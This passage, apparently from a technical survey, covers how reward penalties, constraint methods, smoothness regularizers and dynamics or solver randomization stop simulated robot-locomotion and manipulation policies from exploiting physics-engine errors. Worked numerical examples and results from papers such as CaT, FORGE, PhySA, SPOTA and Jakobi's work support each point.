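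The tracking terms already limit some exploits. A robot that gains speed from an engine error earns nothing extra once it exceeds the commanded speed, whereas a reward for maximum speed would keep increasing. The penalty on vertical speed discourages robots from bouncing off the floor with energy that no motor supplied. If the trunk moves up and down at a typical 0.5 meters per second, the robot loses $4 \times 0.5^2 = 1$ per second, as much as perfect speed tracking earns. The same penalty applies to a jump powered entirely by the legs.

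The torque weight also looks reasonable. When each of ANYmal's twelve joints applies 20 newton-meters, the penalty is about 0.1 per second. At 80 newton-meters it is about 1.5 per second, which cancels the maximum reward from the two tracking terms.

Two other weights are harder to understand. A joint that swings 0.3 radians to either side twice a second has a mean squared acceleration of about 1,100 rad²/s⁴. At a weight of 0.001, the penalty for this joint alone would exceed the reward for perfect speed tracking, yet the robot learned to walk. The penalty for scraping one knee along the ground for a whole episode would be only a thousandth of the speed reward. The training code probably scaled these quantities differently from the published formula, so copying the weights into another program could produce a very different reward.

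Penalty weights also vary widely between robots. Menlo's *reinforcement learning reward design* gives the penalty on change in action a weight of 1.0 for a humanoid, while osrbot's *Design Notes*, from a small walking-robot project, gives it 0.004. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because an action of 1 can mean a different joint angle on each robot. When Rudin and colleagues moved from ANYmal to the Unitree A1, which weighs a quarter as much, they had to reduce the torque penalty.

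### What each penalty discourages

The table gives common forms of eight penalties. A team multiplies each amount by a weight and subtracts it from the reward.

| Penalty | Amount | Exploit it discourages | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torque | $\sum_j \tau_j^2$ | Relying on motors with unlimited strength | Fast motion at low torque |
| Mechanical power | $\sum_j \lvert \tau_j \dot q_j\rvert$ | Full torque at speeds where real motors weaken | Energy created by the engine |
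| Joint acceleration | $\sum_j \ddot q_j^2$ | Twitching that gains energy from the integrator | Slow pushing against a contact that creeps |
| Change of action | $\lVert a_t - a_{t-1}\rVert^2$ | Bang-bang control | Holding a command at its limit |
| Foot slip | $\sum_f c_f \lVert v_f\rVert^2$ | Skidding on a floor with unrealistic friction | Slow creep |
| Impact force | $\sum_f \max(0, \lVert F_f\rVert - F_{\max})$ | Hard landings and pressing through surfaces | Contacts that the engine misses |
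| Body collision | $n_c$ | Knocking body parts together or pushing off with a knee | Parts that pass through each other with collisions off |
| Joint limits | $\sum_j \max(0,\, q_j - q_j^{\max},\, q_j^{\min} - q_j)$ | Bouncing off a simulated joint stop | Any exploit within the normal range |

In the slip penalty, $c_f$ is 1 while foot $f$ touches the ground and 0 otherwise. Squaring the speed makes the penalty for slow slipping very small. A foot that creeps at 1 centimeter per second receives a penalty 10,000 times smaller than one that skids at 1 meter per second, though it may creep for the whole episode.

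A power penalty can make an exploit more rewarding if the exploit supplies energy that the motors would otherwise provide. Suppose a gait needs 200 watts, and an integration error supplies 50 of them. The motors then deliver only 150 watts, so the policy receives a smaller penalty than it would under correct physics. The penalty still discourages bang-bang commands that draw impossible power from ideal motors, because that power comes from the motors and is counted.

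Some code computes the power penalty by summing $\tau_j \dot q_j$ over the joints without taking absolute values, so a joint that brakes with 200 watts cancels one that drives with 200 watts. The power penalty is also zero for a motor that holds a joint still against a load, which does no mechanical work even though the current heats its windings. A torque penalty covers that case.

In Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.rewards*, the penalty for exceeding a joint's speed limit stops growing at 1 radian per second over the limit, to avoid huge penalties, so a joint that is 10 radians per second too fast gets the same penalty as one that is 1 too fast. The impact penalty uses the net force on each body, so a foot wedged between two walls could register almost no force. The penalty for requesting more torque than a motor can produce works only when Isaac Lab calculates the motor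 torque itself, because it can't retrieve the value if the physics engine calculates it internally.

A penalty on the change of action also charges for fast, smooth leg swings that the robot needs. mjlab, a training framework built on MuJoCo, therefore offers a second-order version as well:

$$\|a_t - 2a_{t-1} + a_{t-2}\|^2$$

This term is zero for a command that rises at a constant rate, however fast. For a command that alternates between $x$ and $-x$, it is $16x^2$, compared with $4x^2$ for the ordinary version.

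### A force penalty tested on a real arm

Noseworthy, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *FORGE*, measured what one penalty contributes on hardware. They trained a robot arm in simulation to insert pegs, mesh gears and thread nuts, and subtracted reward when the contact force exceeded a threshold:

$$r_{\text{force}} = -\beta\,\max\big(0,\ \|F\| - F_{\text{th}}\big)$$

They also trained policies without this term and ran both kinds on the real arm, 45 times per task, at the same controller stiffness. For the peg, the success rate was 84% with the penalty and 71% without it. For the gear, it was 98% with the penalty and 73% without it. The peg difference alone could be chance, but the gear difference is unlikely to be. On the peg task, the penalty nearly halved the average force, from 10.7 to 5.5 newtons. Without the penalty, the nut always slipped out of the gripper.

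The penalty clearly helped the policies transfer, but it may not have closed a simulator exploit, because pressing too hard can dislodge a real part even if the simulator calculates every force correctly.

### How large a weight has to be

Suppose a trembling gait earns 0.2 more task reward per step than a smooth one, because the trembling draws energy from the integrator. Its squared change of action averages 4, compared with 0.5 for the smooth gait. With a penalty weight $w$, the trembling stops paying when

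$$w\,(4 - 0.5) > 0.2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w > \frac{0.2}{3.5} \approx 0.057$$

At a penalty weight of 0.05, the trembling gait is still ahead by 0.025 per step, but at 0.06 it is behind by 0.01. LeggedGym-Ex is a descendant of Rudin and colleagues' training code, and its documentation page *Developing Custom Reward Functions* gives 0.001 as an example of a small penalty weight. That weight would reduce the trembling gait's 0.2 advantage by only 0.0035.

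Training can also choose a weaker tremble. Let $x$ be its size, from 0 for none to 1 for the full tremble, and suppose the extra task reward grows in proportion to $x$. The part of the penalty due to trembling grows with the square, so the net gain is

$$0.2\,x - 3.5\,w\,x^2$$

With $w = 0.06$, the full tremble loses reward, but a tremble about half the size still gains 0.048 per step. Doubling the weight halves the most profitable size but never reduces it to zero. A penalty proportional to $x$ could remove the tremble completely. The threshold of 0.057 makes trembles of every size unprofitable only if the extra reward also grows with the square of $x$, as the energy gained from explicit Euler does.

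Nobody knows the 0.2 in advance. If a contact bug found later in training yields 2 per step with the same trembling, the required weight rises to 0.57. A team that raises the weight only after seeing each exploit will always respond too late, and setting it very high from the start causes other problems.

### Standing still and falling early

If the penalties for moving are too large, a policy may stand still. At a command of 0.5 meters per second, Rudin and colleagues' speed term gives 0.37 per second for standing still and 1 for perfect tracking. Leaving aside the other reward terms, walking is therefore worthwhile only if it adds less than 0.63 per second in penalties. At a command of 0.25 meters per second, the reward for standing still rises to 0.78, and penalties of 0.22 are enough to stop the robot. The osrbot project counters this with a separate penalty of 4.6 for standing still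 when told to move.

If the total reward at each step becomes negative, the policy may do better by ending the episode early. For example, if the net reward is −0.1 per step and there is no discounting, a robot that stays up for 20 seconds takes 1,000 steps and gets a return of −100, while one that falls after a second gets −5.

Teams can reward staying upright or penalize falling. LeggedGym-Ex's *legged_robot_config.py* has a setting, on by default, that replaces a negative total reward with zero, so falling no longer helps the robot avoid negative rewards. But once a step's total has reached zero, more violent motion in that step doesn't lower the reward further, so the setting weakens the penalties when the motion is worst.

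A survival bonus can also backfire. In *PhySA*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid with a reward written by Eureka, a system that uses a language model to write reward code. The humanoid received about 5 points per step for staying upright. In 150 test episodes, it ended less than 3 millimeters from where it started, with its legs oscillating in place. A real robot could collect the same bonus, so the problem was the reward, not the physics.

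A strict force limit can make a task impossible. Noseworthy and colleagues tested a snap-fit buckle that needed 15 newtons to close, so a policy that stayed below 7.5 newtons could never finish. They made the force threshold one of the policy's inputs and varied it during training. On the real arm, the threshold started at 7.5 newtons and rose by 5 newtons after each attempt that the policy classified as a failure. The arm closed the buckle in all ten trials, nine times on the third attempt.

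### Constraints as terminations

A motor's torque limit is a fact about the hardware, and a team shouldn't have to find it by adjusting weights. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, treat such limits as constraints. When the robot violates one, their method, Constraints as Terminations, reduces all the reward from that moment on:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\Big(\prod_{t'\le t}\gamma\,(1-\delta_{t'})\Big)\,r_t\right], \qquad \delta = \max_i\; p_i^{\max}\,\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{c_i^{+}}{c_i^{\max}},\,0,\,1\right)$$

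Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $c_i^{+}$ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit $i$, and $c_i^{\max}$ is a running average of the largest recent violations. $p_i^{\max}$ is the largest share of future reward that a violation can remove. The simulation continues after a violation, so the policy can learn to recover.

If a joint exceeds its torque limit by half the recent maximum and $p_i^{\max}$ is 0.25, then $\delta$ is 0.125. With a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, the expected future reward is about 100, so this one violation reduces it by about 12.5. A fixed penalty has to exceed the reward gained from the exploit, but this loss grows automatically as the policy's reward increases. Because $c_i^{\max}$ shrinks as the policy improves, small violations still cause large losses late in training.

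The method assumes that rewards are never negative. Otherwise a violation would cancel future losses, and the policy could benefit from breaking a limit.

Chane-Sane and colleagues applied more than 60 constraints to Solo-12. They set $p_i^{\max}$ to 1 for trunk and knee collisions and excessive foot forces. For the other constraints, including those on torque, joint speed, joint acceleration and change of action, they raised it from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, which left the policy room to explore.

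On flat ground in simulation, averaged over four training runs, the policies exceeded a torque limit 0.5% of the time and earned a return of 683. Policies trained with N-P3O, an earlier and more complicated constraint method, did so 8% of the time and earned 593. Giving every constraint the full strength of 1 produced a return of zero, and so did ending all future reward at any violation, because such strict rules left the policies little chance to learn.

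The team also ran policies on the real Solo-12, which climbed stairs, a slope and a high platform on a known course while motion-capture cameras tracked its position. The method can therefore produce policies that work on hardware, but the published comparison doesn't include a well-tuned set of ordinary penalties, so it can't show that constraints transfer better.

Constraints can still be violated. At 50 commands per second, a 0.5% violation rate still means five commands in a 20-second episode. More importantly, the simulator calculates every quantity the constraints check. If a contact error launches the robot while all torques, speeds and forces stay within their limits, $\delta$ remains zero.

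### Smoothness imposed on the policy

Teams can also make the network itself smoother, by adding a term to the training objective instead of the reward. In a method called CAPS (conditioning for action policy smoothness), training minimizes two differences along with its usual objective:

$$\lambda_T\,\|\pi(s_{t+1})-\pi(s_t)\| + \lambda_S\,\|\pi(\tilde s_t)-\pi(s_t)\|$$

One term penalizes differences between the policy's outputs at consecutive steps. Another penalizes differences between its outputs for the real input $s_t$ and a slightly altered copy $\tilde s_t$, so that a small change in the sensor readings doesn't cause a large change in the command.

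The temporal term resembles a penalty on the change of action, but it applies to the network's average output. A reward penalty usually applies to the commands sent to the robot, which include random exploration noise. If this noise is independent and has a standard deviation of 0.2 in each of twelve commands, it raises the squared change by $2 \times 12 \times 0.2^2 = 0.96$ on average, nearly twice the smooth gait's 0.5. A heavy reward penalty therefore pushes the policy to stop exploring, even if its gait is already smooth.

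Lipschitz-constrained policies aim for a general limit on how strongly the output responds to the input:

$$\|\pi(s)-\pi(s')\| \le K\,\|s-s'\|$$

Training only penalizes steep responses, so the limit is approximate. A gentle response should also help with noise from real sensors. Rudin and colleagues added noise of up to 1.5 radians per second to the joint speeds in training. If a policy changes its target angle by 0.1 radians for each radian per second of joint speed, that noise shifts the target by up to 0.15 radians.

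A Lipschitz limit doesn't always prevent trembling. Many policies, including ANYmal's, receive their previous action as an input. A policy that reverses it, so that $a_t = -a_{t-1}$, can switch between the two extremes at every step with a $K$ of only 1. The temporal term in CAPS would discourage this. Neither method stops a policy from exploiting the simulator slowly and smoothly, for example by leaning on a cabinet that creeps.

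Fu and colleagues add that smoothness terms need tuning for each robot and can destabilize early training if they are too strong.

### A 59.5% reduction that shrank to 7.2%

In PhySA, Fu and colleagues adjusted the penalties during training. After every 2.5 million training steps, a program checked whether stability, energy efficiency or episode reward had worsened or stalled. It could then raise the penalty on particular joints, remove a term or leave the reward unchanged. The reward also included a score from a vision-language model that rated how good the motion looked in short clips.

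This score favored rough motion. Across four such models, clips with higher joint acceleration received better scores (average correlation 0.66). Training with the score but without the penalty adjustments raised joint acceleration by 136%, while the adjustments alone reduced it by 29.8%.

The main comparison was with Prompt2Policy, which also uses a vision-language model's score as reward. In one long training run per method on a MuJoCo humanoid, PhySA's joint acceleration was 59.5% lower. When Fu and colleagues trained both methods from scratch three times, the reduction was only 7.2% (p = 0.45). If the methods were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least that large almost half the time.

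Three runs are too few to show that PhySA has no effect. If the p-value comes from the paired t-test that Fu and colleagues describe, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly a 40% reduction to a 26% increase. The original 59.5% lies outside this interval. Luck may not explain the whole difference, because the long run continued from earlier checkpoints while the new runs started from scratch.

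Testing the same policies more often would not have revealed the problem. In eight paired episodes from the long run, PhySA's policy used 43% less mechanical power (t = −13.5). Because all the episodes came from the same two trained policies, they are good evidence that one policy was smoother than the other, but almost no evidence about which training method is better. Studies that compare penalties need several independent training runs per method, because a single run can at most suggest what to test.

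The benefit didn't carry over to other simulations either. In Isaac Lab, joint acceleration was 2.2% lower, and about 1% lower after Fu and colleagues multiplied the smoothness weight by 50 or 60, with p-values between 0.71 and 0.91. On a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid, the reward at first deducted 10 points at every step, because the survival bonus required a height of 1.1 meters and the G1 stands only 0.79 meters tall. With this corrected, the reduction was 1.7%, and the best of 38 settings reached 4.8%. Of 38 settings, about two would be expected to pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. Fu and colleagues ran no hardware trials.

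Fu and colleagues think the physics time step explains much of the failure in Isaac Lab. When they retrained in MuJoCo with a step of 1/60 of a second, joint acceleration rose almost fivefold, because coarser steps no longer smoothed out spikes at contact. A penalty on squared acceleration would grow about 25-fold at the same weight. Teams that shorten the time step to close an integration exploit may therefore have to retune their acceleration penalty.

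### Whether saving energy produces natural gaits

Rudin and colleagues' results only partly support the idea that an energy penalty alone produces natural gaits, as one might expect given that animals tend to move economically. ANYmal always learned to trot, although no term in the reward specified a gait. But the same effort penalties allowed it to drag a leg until the team adjusted the weights. The two-legged robot Cassie didn't learn to walk properly until they added a reward for standing on one foot.

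PhySA's long run is a clearer case of saving energy in an unnatural way. The policy's joints moved 35% more slowly, but its torques rose by 6%. Two hip joints accounted for 95% of the power saving, while the trunk and arms used 26% more power. In a separate analysis, the policy moved a few joints and held the rest almost still, with 92.8% of its commands at their limits. A penalty on changes in commands doesn't penalize constant commands, even if they demand a lot of effort.

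The result also depends on whether the penalty counts energy per second or per meter. Suppose a robot uses 120 watts at 0.5 meters per second and 200 watts at 1 meter per second. The slow gait uses less energy per second but more per meter, 240 joules compared with 200. A penalty on energy per second therefore favors the slow gait, or standing still if the task reward is weak enough.

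## Randomizing the dynamics during training

Dynamics randomization doesn't require the team to predict what the policy will do, whereas a penalty only works against behavior the team has thought to penalize. The training program keeps changing physical parameters such as mass, friction and delay, so the policy has to earn its reward under many different values. An exploit that depends on one wrong value then fails in many episodes.

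The objective is to maximize the average return over a distribution of simulators:

$$\theta^{\star} = \arg\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p_\phi}\big[J(\theta,\xi)\big]$$

As before, $\xi$ is one full set of parameters, and $p_\phi$ is the distribution of $\xi$. Randomization adds only one step to the usual training cycle. Before each episode, the program draws a new $\xi$ from $p_\phi$ for each simulated robot.

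Jayanti, Yamazaki and colleagues (2026), in *HIGenNTO*, list the ranges they used to train the Unitree G1 humanoid to climb stairs, sit on chairs and carry boxes:

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Robot friction coefficient | 0.3 to 1.6 static, 0.3 to 1.2 sliding |
| Robot restitution | 0 to 0.5 |
| Object friction coefficient | 0.1 to 0.6 |
| Object restitution | 0 to 1 |
| Object mass | 1 to 4 times the original |
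| Object inertia | 0.5 to 1.5 times the original |
| Trunk's center of mass | Shifted up to 2.5 cm lengthwise, 5 cm sideways or vertically |
| Joint position bias | Up to 0.01 radians either way |
| Random pushes | Every 1 to 3 seconds, up to 0.5 m/s and 0.78 rad/s |

The team also added noise to the sensor readings. All the randomization applied to the robot, the objects or outside disturbances, while the physics engine kept a fixed rate of 200 steps per simulated second. The team ran the policies on a real G1 in four tasks, but their experiments compare ways of generating motions and learning from them, so they don't show how much the randomization contributed.

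### Jakobi's unreliable simulations

The idea is older than deep reinforcement learning. *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) describes evolving robot controllers in simulation for use on real robots. It divides a simulation into features that correspond to something real and artifacts that exist only to fill gaps in the simulation. A controller that relies on an artifact will probably fail on the real robot.

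Jakobi varied every simulator artifact at random from one trial to the next. A controller that depends on an artifact then scores well in some trials and badly in others, so evolution favors controllers that don't. He also slightly varied the simulated features that correspond to the real world, to produce controllers that could tolerate inaccurate modeling.

The variation has to happen between trials. *Noise and The Reality Gap*, by Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, describes earlier experiments with a simulated Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot. When the simulation had more noise than the real robot, some controllers evolved to use the noise. They scored well in simulation and failed badly on the robot. The noise was present in every trial, so a controller could rely on it like any other feature.

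Jakobi tested his method with a deliberately crude simulation of about 300 lines of code. A Khepera robot had to drive down a corridor, remember which side a light had shone from, and turn to that side at a T-junction. The simulation had no T-junction, so when the robot reached the end of the first corridor, the program turned it by 90 degrees and put it in the middle of a second one.

Jakobi's simulation had a solid wall behind the robot, where the real maze had an opening. In some trials, the sensors that pointed at this wall returned their maximum value, and in others they returned low or random values. Jakobi also varied the width of the corridors from 13 to 23 centimeters. Controllers that scored reliably in this simulation worked robustly in the real maze.

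According to Jakobi, the hardest part is identifying the artifacts, which can be subtle. This seriously limits the method's use against simulator exploits, because a team that knew about a faulty contact calculation would probably fix it rather than randomize it. Modern randomization also mostly varies what Jakobi would have called real features, such as mass and friction. The integrator and the contact solver are artifacts in his sense, and usually stay the same across episodes.

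### When an exploit survives the average

Randomization doesn't remove every exploit that sometimes fails, because training maximizes an average. Suppose an exploit gains 3 units of return in 90% of draws and loses 10 in the rest. Its average effect is

$$0.9\times 3 - 0.1\times 10 = 1.7$$

so training still favors it. If it works in only 70% of draws, the average is −0.9, and training turns against it. In general, an exploit that gains $G$ when it works and loses $L$ when it fails pays off if the share of draws in which it works exceeds

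$$\frac{L}{G+L}$$

which is about 77% in this example. The real robot is a single case, however. If the exploit fails there, the robot loses 10 every time, even though the policy gained 1.7 on average in training.

Ensemble Policy Optimization (EPOpt) gives more weight to failures by maximizing the average return over a chosen fraction of the draws with the lowest returns. If the exploit's failures are the lowest returns and the team trains on the worst 10% of draws, the exploit scores −10 and disappears. If the team trains on the worst half, the exploit still gains 0.4 on average. Muratore and colleagues found that EPOpt performed somewhat worse in the standard simulator but better in difficult ones, such as those with low friction.

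### Errors that every draw contains

Whether an exploit fails often enough depends on which parameters the team varies. Take a robot that learns to run around a bend with a radius of 1 meter at 3 meters per second, because the simulated floor has too much grip. The turn needs a friction coefficient of

$$\mu = \frac{v^2}{g\,r} = \frac{3^2}{9.81\times 1} \approx 0.92$$

If the program draws the coefficient evenly from 0.3 to 1.2, the robot can make the turn in only about 31% of draws. With the same gain of 3 and loss of 10, the exploit now yields an average loss of about 6. Randomization works well here because the exploit depends on the parameter that varies.

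Randomizing the mass gives the policy no reason to avoid a twitch that gains energy from explicit Euler integration, because the twitch gains energy in every draw. For the spring described earlier, with $\omega h = 0.1$, the energy grew about 145-fold in 500 steps. Varying the mass by 20% either way changes the growth to between 63-fold and 500-fold.

The same applies to the gap that MuJoCo's contact model leaves under a skidding foot. When the foot moves at 2 meters per second and the time step is 0.005 seconds, friction coefficients from 0.3 to 1.2 produce gaps of 3 to 12 millimeters, so the foot can clear a 2-millimeter ledge whichever coefficient is drawn.

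### Policies that recognize the draw

A policy with memory can behave differently for each random draw of the dynamics. It might push a foot against the floor, measure how far it slides, and use the result for the rest of the episode. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* that the best policy under randomization generally depends on what happened earlier in the episode. Many teams therefore use recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next.

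Memory helps a policy adapt to the real robot, but it also makes some exploits profitable again. The exploit that worked in 70% of draws lost 0.9 on average when the policy always used it. If the policy can tell the draws apart and uses the exploit only where it works, it gains

$$0.7\times 3 = 2.1$$

If finding out whether the exploit works reduces the reward by 0.5 per episode, the net gain is still 1.6. Selective use increases the expected reward whenever the exploit works in more than about 17% of draws, compared with 77% for a policy without memory.

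On the real robot, the policy acts as it did in the simulated draws that looked most similar. If the real floor slides like the simulated floors on which the exploit failed, the policy will avoid the exploit. But if the exploit depends on a solver error that every draw shared, the policy cannot detect from the robot's first movements that the error is missing.

### Early successes and SPOTA's hardware tests

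Randomization became popular because it worked on real robots. In an influential 2018 paper, Peng and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to push a puck to a target, then transferred the policy to a real arm. Vuong, Vikram and colleagues recount in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer* (2019) that Peng's team varied the masses and damping of the arm's links, among other conditions. Also in 2018, OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn objects in its fingers, randomizing friction, joint damping and visual appearance.

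In 2019, OpenAI automated the choice of ranges for a robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's cube. Its method, automatic domain randomization, started with a single simulator configuration and widened a range whenever the policy performed well at its edge. Engineers therefore don't have to guess how much variation a policy can handle. But the method measures performance in simulation, so it also widens a range when the policy succeeds at the edge because of a solver error.

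Muratore and colleagues' SPOTA algorithm, based on their theory of simulation optimization bias, tests whether a policy has trained on enough simulators. It first trains a candidate policy on one set of randomly drawn simulators, then trains several copies of the candidate further, each on a new set. It compares each copy with the candidate on the copy's simulators, using the same starting positions and sensor noise for both. The copy has an advantage there, so if it hardly outperforms the candidate, the candidate hasn't adapted too closely to the simulators it trained on.

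The algorithm averages these differences in return to get $\bar G$, then resamples them many times to calculate an upper confidence bound. Training stops when

$$2\bar G - Q_\alpha\big[\bar G^{B}\big] \le \beta$$

where $Q_\alpha[\bar G^{B}]$ is a low percentile of the resampled averages and $\beta$ is the largest loss the team will accept. Otherwise SPOTA draws more simulators and starts another round. The rule can't detect an exploit that works in every draw, because the candidate and all its copies can use it equally well, which leaves the differences small.

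Muratore and colleagues tested SPOTA on two machines, one that had to keep a ball at the center of a tilting plate and one that had to balance a pole on a moving cart. They ran 40 trials per policy on the plate and 10 on the cart. Policies trained without randomization solved both tasks in simulation, but on hardware they succeeded in only 2 trials on the plate and none on the cart. The policies trained with SPOTA and EPOpt succeeded in most cases.

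This is good evidence that randomization helped on these machines, but weaker evidence for the stopping rule, because EPOpt transferred without it. The researchers wrote the equations of motion for both machines by hand, so the tests didn't involve a general-purpose contact solver. On the cart, all the policies did worse than expected, which the researchers attribute to effects missing from their simulator, such as wear on a plastic gear. SPOTA also requires a lot of simulation. With ten copies, each trained on as many simulators as the candidate, only one eleventh of the simulated experience goes into training the policy that will run on the robot.

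### What the theory guarantees

Chen and colleagues proved limits on how badly a randomized policy can do in the real world. They define the gap of a policy $\pi$ as the difference between the best possible real return and the return that $\pi$ earns:

$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = V^{*}_{M^{*}} - V^{\pi}_{M^{*}}$$

Here $M^{*}$ is the real world, which they assume is one of the $M$ simulators used in training, though nobody knows which one.

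They start with a policy that loses at most $C$ in each of the $M$ simulators, compared with the best policy for that simulator, so its total loss is at most $MC$. Training on randomized simulators finds the policy with the highest average return, so the trained policy's total loss is also at most $MC$. No individual loss is negative, so the same bound holds for each simulator, including the one that matches reality. The factor $M$ is there because the trained policy might do well in every simulator except that one.

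To find a small $C$, Chen and colleagues constructed policies that learn about their simulator as they act. The resulting bound is

$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = O\!\left(D\sqrt{M^{3}H\log(MH)}\right)$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode and $D$ limits how long the robot needs, on average, to get from any state to any other. In the worst case, a policy's loss could grow in proportion to $H$. Under this bound, it grows only slightly faster than $\sqrt H$, so an episode four times as long roughly halves the bound on the loss per step. A policy without memory can't achieve this in general, because it can't work out which simulator it is in.

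The assumptions exclude many exploits. If every simulator contains the same solver error, none of them matches the real world, and the bound doesn't apply to the policy's real return. The limit $D$ also rules out mistakes that a robot can't undo, such as a humanoid falling and being unable to get up. Chen and colleagues prove that without a finite $D$, the gap can grow in proportion to $H$. They also assume that training finds the policy that is best on average, which reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee. The theory therefore supports randomizing an unknown friction coefficient but doesn't cover a wrong friction law.

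### A quadruped that walked without randomization

In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) call randomization "neither necessary nor sufficient" in some settings. They worked with Laikago, a four-legged Unitree robot. An earlier project's policies for similar gaits on the same robot had failed to transfer without further adaptation on the hardware.

Xie and colleagues trained trotting and pacing policies without dynamics randomization, and the policies worked on the real robot. The researchers then made the conditions harder until the robot could no longer stay up for 10 seconds. The table gives the most extreme condition it could handle, with simulated values averaged over three policies:

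| Test | Trot, simulated | Trot, real | Pace, simulated | Pace, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added mass | 9 kg | 10 kg | 20 kg | 8 kg |
| Lowest joint stiffness | 27 Nm/rad | 27 Nm/rad | 23 Nm/rad | 30 Nm/rad |
| Added delay | 17 ms | 16 ms | 17 ms | 16 ms |
| Uphill slope | 11° | 4° | 13° | 4° |
| Downhill slope | 6° | 6° | 11° | 6° |

Typically, the real robot's delay was below 4 milliseconds and the manufacturer's figure for its body mass was within 5%, so the policies had plenty of tolerance for both. The simulation greatly overstated how steep a slope the robot could climb, which makes the uphill results less reassuring. The researchers tested only one policy per gait on hardware because they feared damaging the robot.

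Xie and colleagues attribute the earlier failures to two design choices. The earlier policies didn't receive the robot's body velocity as an input, and the joints had a stiffness of 220, compared with 40 in the new experiments. They conclude that randomization alone isn't enough with such choices. This agrees with the Minitaur experiments, in which random pushes didn't make up for a poor motor model. Xie and colleagues recommend randomizing only parameters that cause failures in tests between simulators, because unnecessary randomization made policies more cautious with little gain in robustness.

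The study is good evidence that a team can sometimes do without randomization, but its policies had little to gain from exploiting physics errors. The reward measured how closely the robot followed a prescribed gait, so extra speed or height from an error would usually have lowered the reward. Exploiting such errors would increase the reward far more if a policy were rewarded for running as fast as possible.

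### What wide ranges cost

A policy trained on a wide range becomes cautious if it can't measure the parameter. Suppose a robot has to choose a speed for the bend in the earlier example. Its reward is proportional to that speed, but it gets nothing if it slips. With friction coefficients spread evenly from 0.3 to 1.2, the best speed is about 2.0 meters per second. On a real floor with a coefficient of 0.8, the robot could take the bend at 2.8. If the team measures the floor and narrows the range to between 0.7 and 0.9, the best speed rises to about 2.6.

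Wide ranges can also prevent learning. Chebotar and colleagues trained a simulated arm to open a drawer while varying the cabinet's sideways position. With a standard deviation of 2 centimeters, the policy learned the task. With 10 centimeters, it reached the handle but didn't open the drawer in the same amount of training. This is only indirect evidence about dynamics, because they varied the layout of the scene and kept the physical parameters constant. They did vary physical properties in a task with a peg on a rope, and many of the sampled versions were impossible to solve because the peg was too big for the hole or the rope was too short.

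Chebotar and colleagues warn that even wider ranges can push joints to their limits and cause a "catastrophic breakdown of the physics simulation". Randomization can then create exploits that the original simulator didn't have. For example, suppose the engine calculates a light joint's damping from the old velocity. At $hb/m = 0.6$, the damper works properly. If a draw halves the joint's inertia and doubles its damping, the value becomes 2.4, and each step multiplies the velocity by −1.4, nearly doubling the joint's energy. A policy with memory could learn to recognize these draws and use the extra energy only there. Teams should therefore check before training that the simulation is stable at combinations of extreme values from the ranges.

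Independent draws can also produce unlikely materials. Sliding friction is normally lower than static friction on real surfaces, but drawing the G1's two values independently and uniformly from the ranges in the table would make it higher in about 35% of draws.

Chen and colleagues' theory gives another reason for narrow ranges. For continuous parameters, the main part of their bound is divided by the probability of drawing a simulator close to the real system. Doubling the width of ten ranges around the same center can make that probability about 1,000 times smaller and weaken the guarantee accordingly.

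The choice of distribution can make a large difference. Vuong and colleagues trained simulated hopping and walking robots in the DART engine and tested them in MuJoCo, which stood in for the real world. They started with the same variance for every mass, damping value and gravity, then adjusted the distribution to raise the return in MuJoCo. Over five runs per robot, the return improved by an average of 102% for the hopper and 80% for the walker. The starting distribution was a weak baseline, since a variance that suits gravity may be far too large for a damping value. The method also needs repeated tests in the target environment, which would be expensive on a real robot.

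### Varying the time step and the solver

Jakobi's argument suggests randomizing the numerical settings too, since no real robot has a time step or a limit on solver iterations. This should work for some exploits, such as the earlier example of a 1-centimeter fingertip slipping through a 2-centimeter panel at 8 meters per second. To avoid detection, the fingertip has to travel at least 3 centimeters between consecutive collision checks, which requires a time step of at least 0.00375 seconds.

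Suppose the policy issues a command every 0.02 seconds, and the program randomly chooses 4, 5, 8, 10 or 20 physics steps per command. The fingertip can cross the panel only with 4 or 5 steps, which is at most 40% of draws. If crossing adds 3 to the reward and failing subtracts 10, attempting the exploit would lower the reward by at least 4.8 on average, and a policy without memory would learn to avoid it.

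Other exploits would still increase reward, but by less. With half the time step, the twitching spring's energy grows 12-fold in 2.5 seconds instead of 145-fold. Training still favors the twitch in every draw unless twitching loses more reward than this smaller gain adds.

Randomizing the time step also takes more computation. The five choices average 9.4 physics steps per command, more than twice as many as a fixed count of 4. A fixed count of 8 would take less computation than the randomized version and would completely stop the fingertip from crossing the panel. Random time steps make more sense against exploits that depend on precise timing, such as a foot that always lands just after a collision check.

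Varying the time step is also difficult in practice. The robots in an Isaac Lab scene share one time step, so a team would have to change it for all of them between batches of training. Fu and colleagues found that measured joint acceleration depends on the time step, so a penalty on acceleration would also vary with the sampled time step. Varying the solver's iteration limit is easier, and could discourage a policy from relying on contact forces that the solver hasn't finished computing, provided that some of the sampled limits are high enough for the solver to converge.

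The evidence for randomizing solver settings is thin. Jayanti and colleagues didn't randomize them, and Xie and colleagues varied only mass, inertia, joint stiffness and delay. Jakobi's maze is the closest test. He varied an artifact of the simulation and the controllers transferred, but he knew in advance where the artifact was. A direct test would be to train several policies with fixed solver settings and several with randomized ones, then rerun all of them with a much shorter time step and a fully converged solver. Randomizing the settings would still leave some errors in every draw, because changing MuJoCo's time step alters the size of the gap under a skidding foot but not the contact law that produces it. Varying the contact law requires a different contact model or a second engine.

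## Testing and training across physics engines

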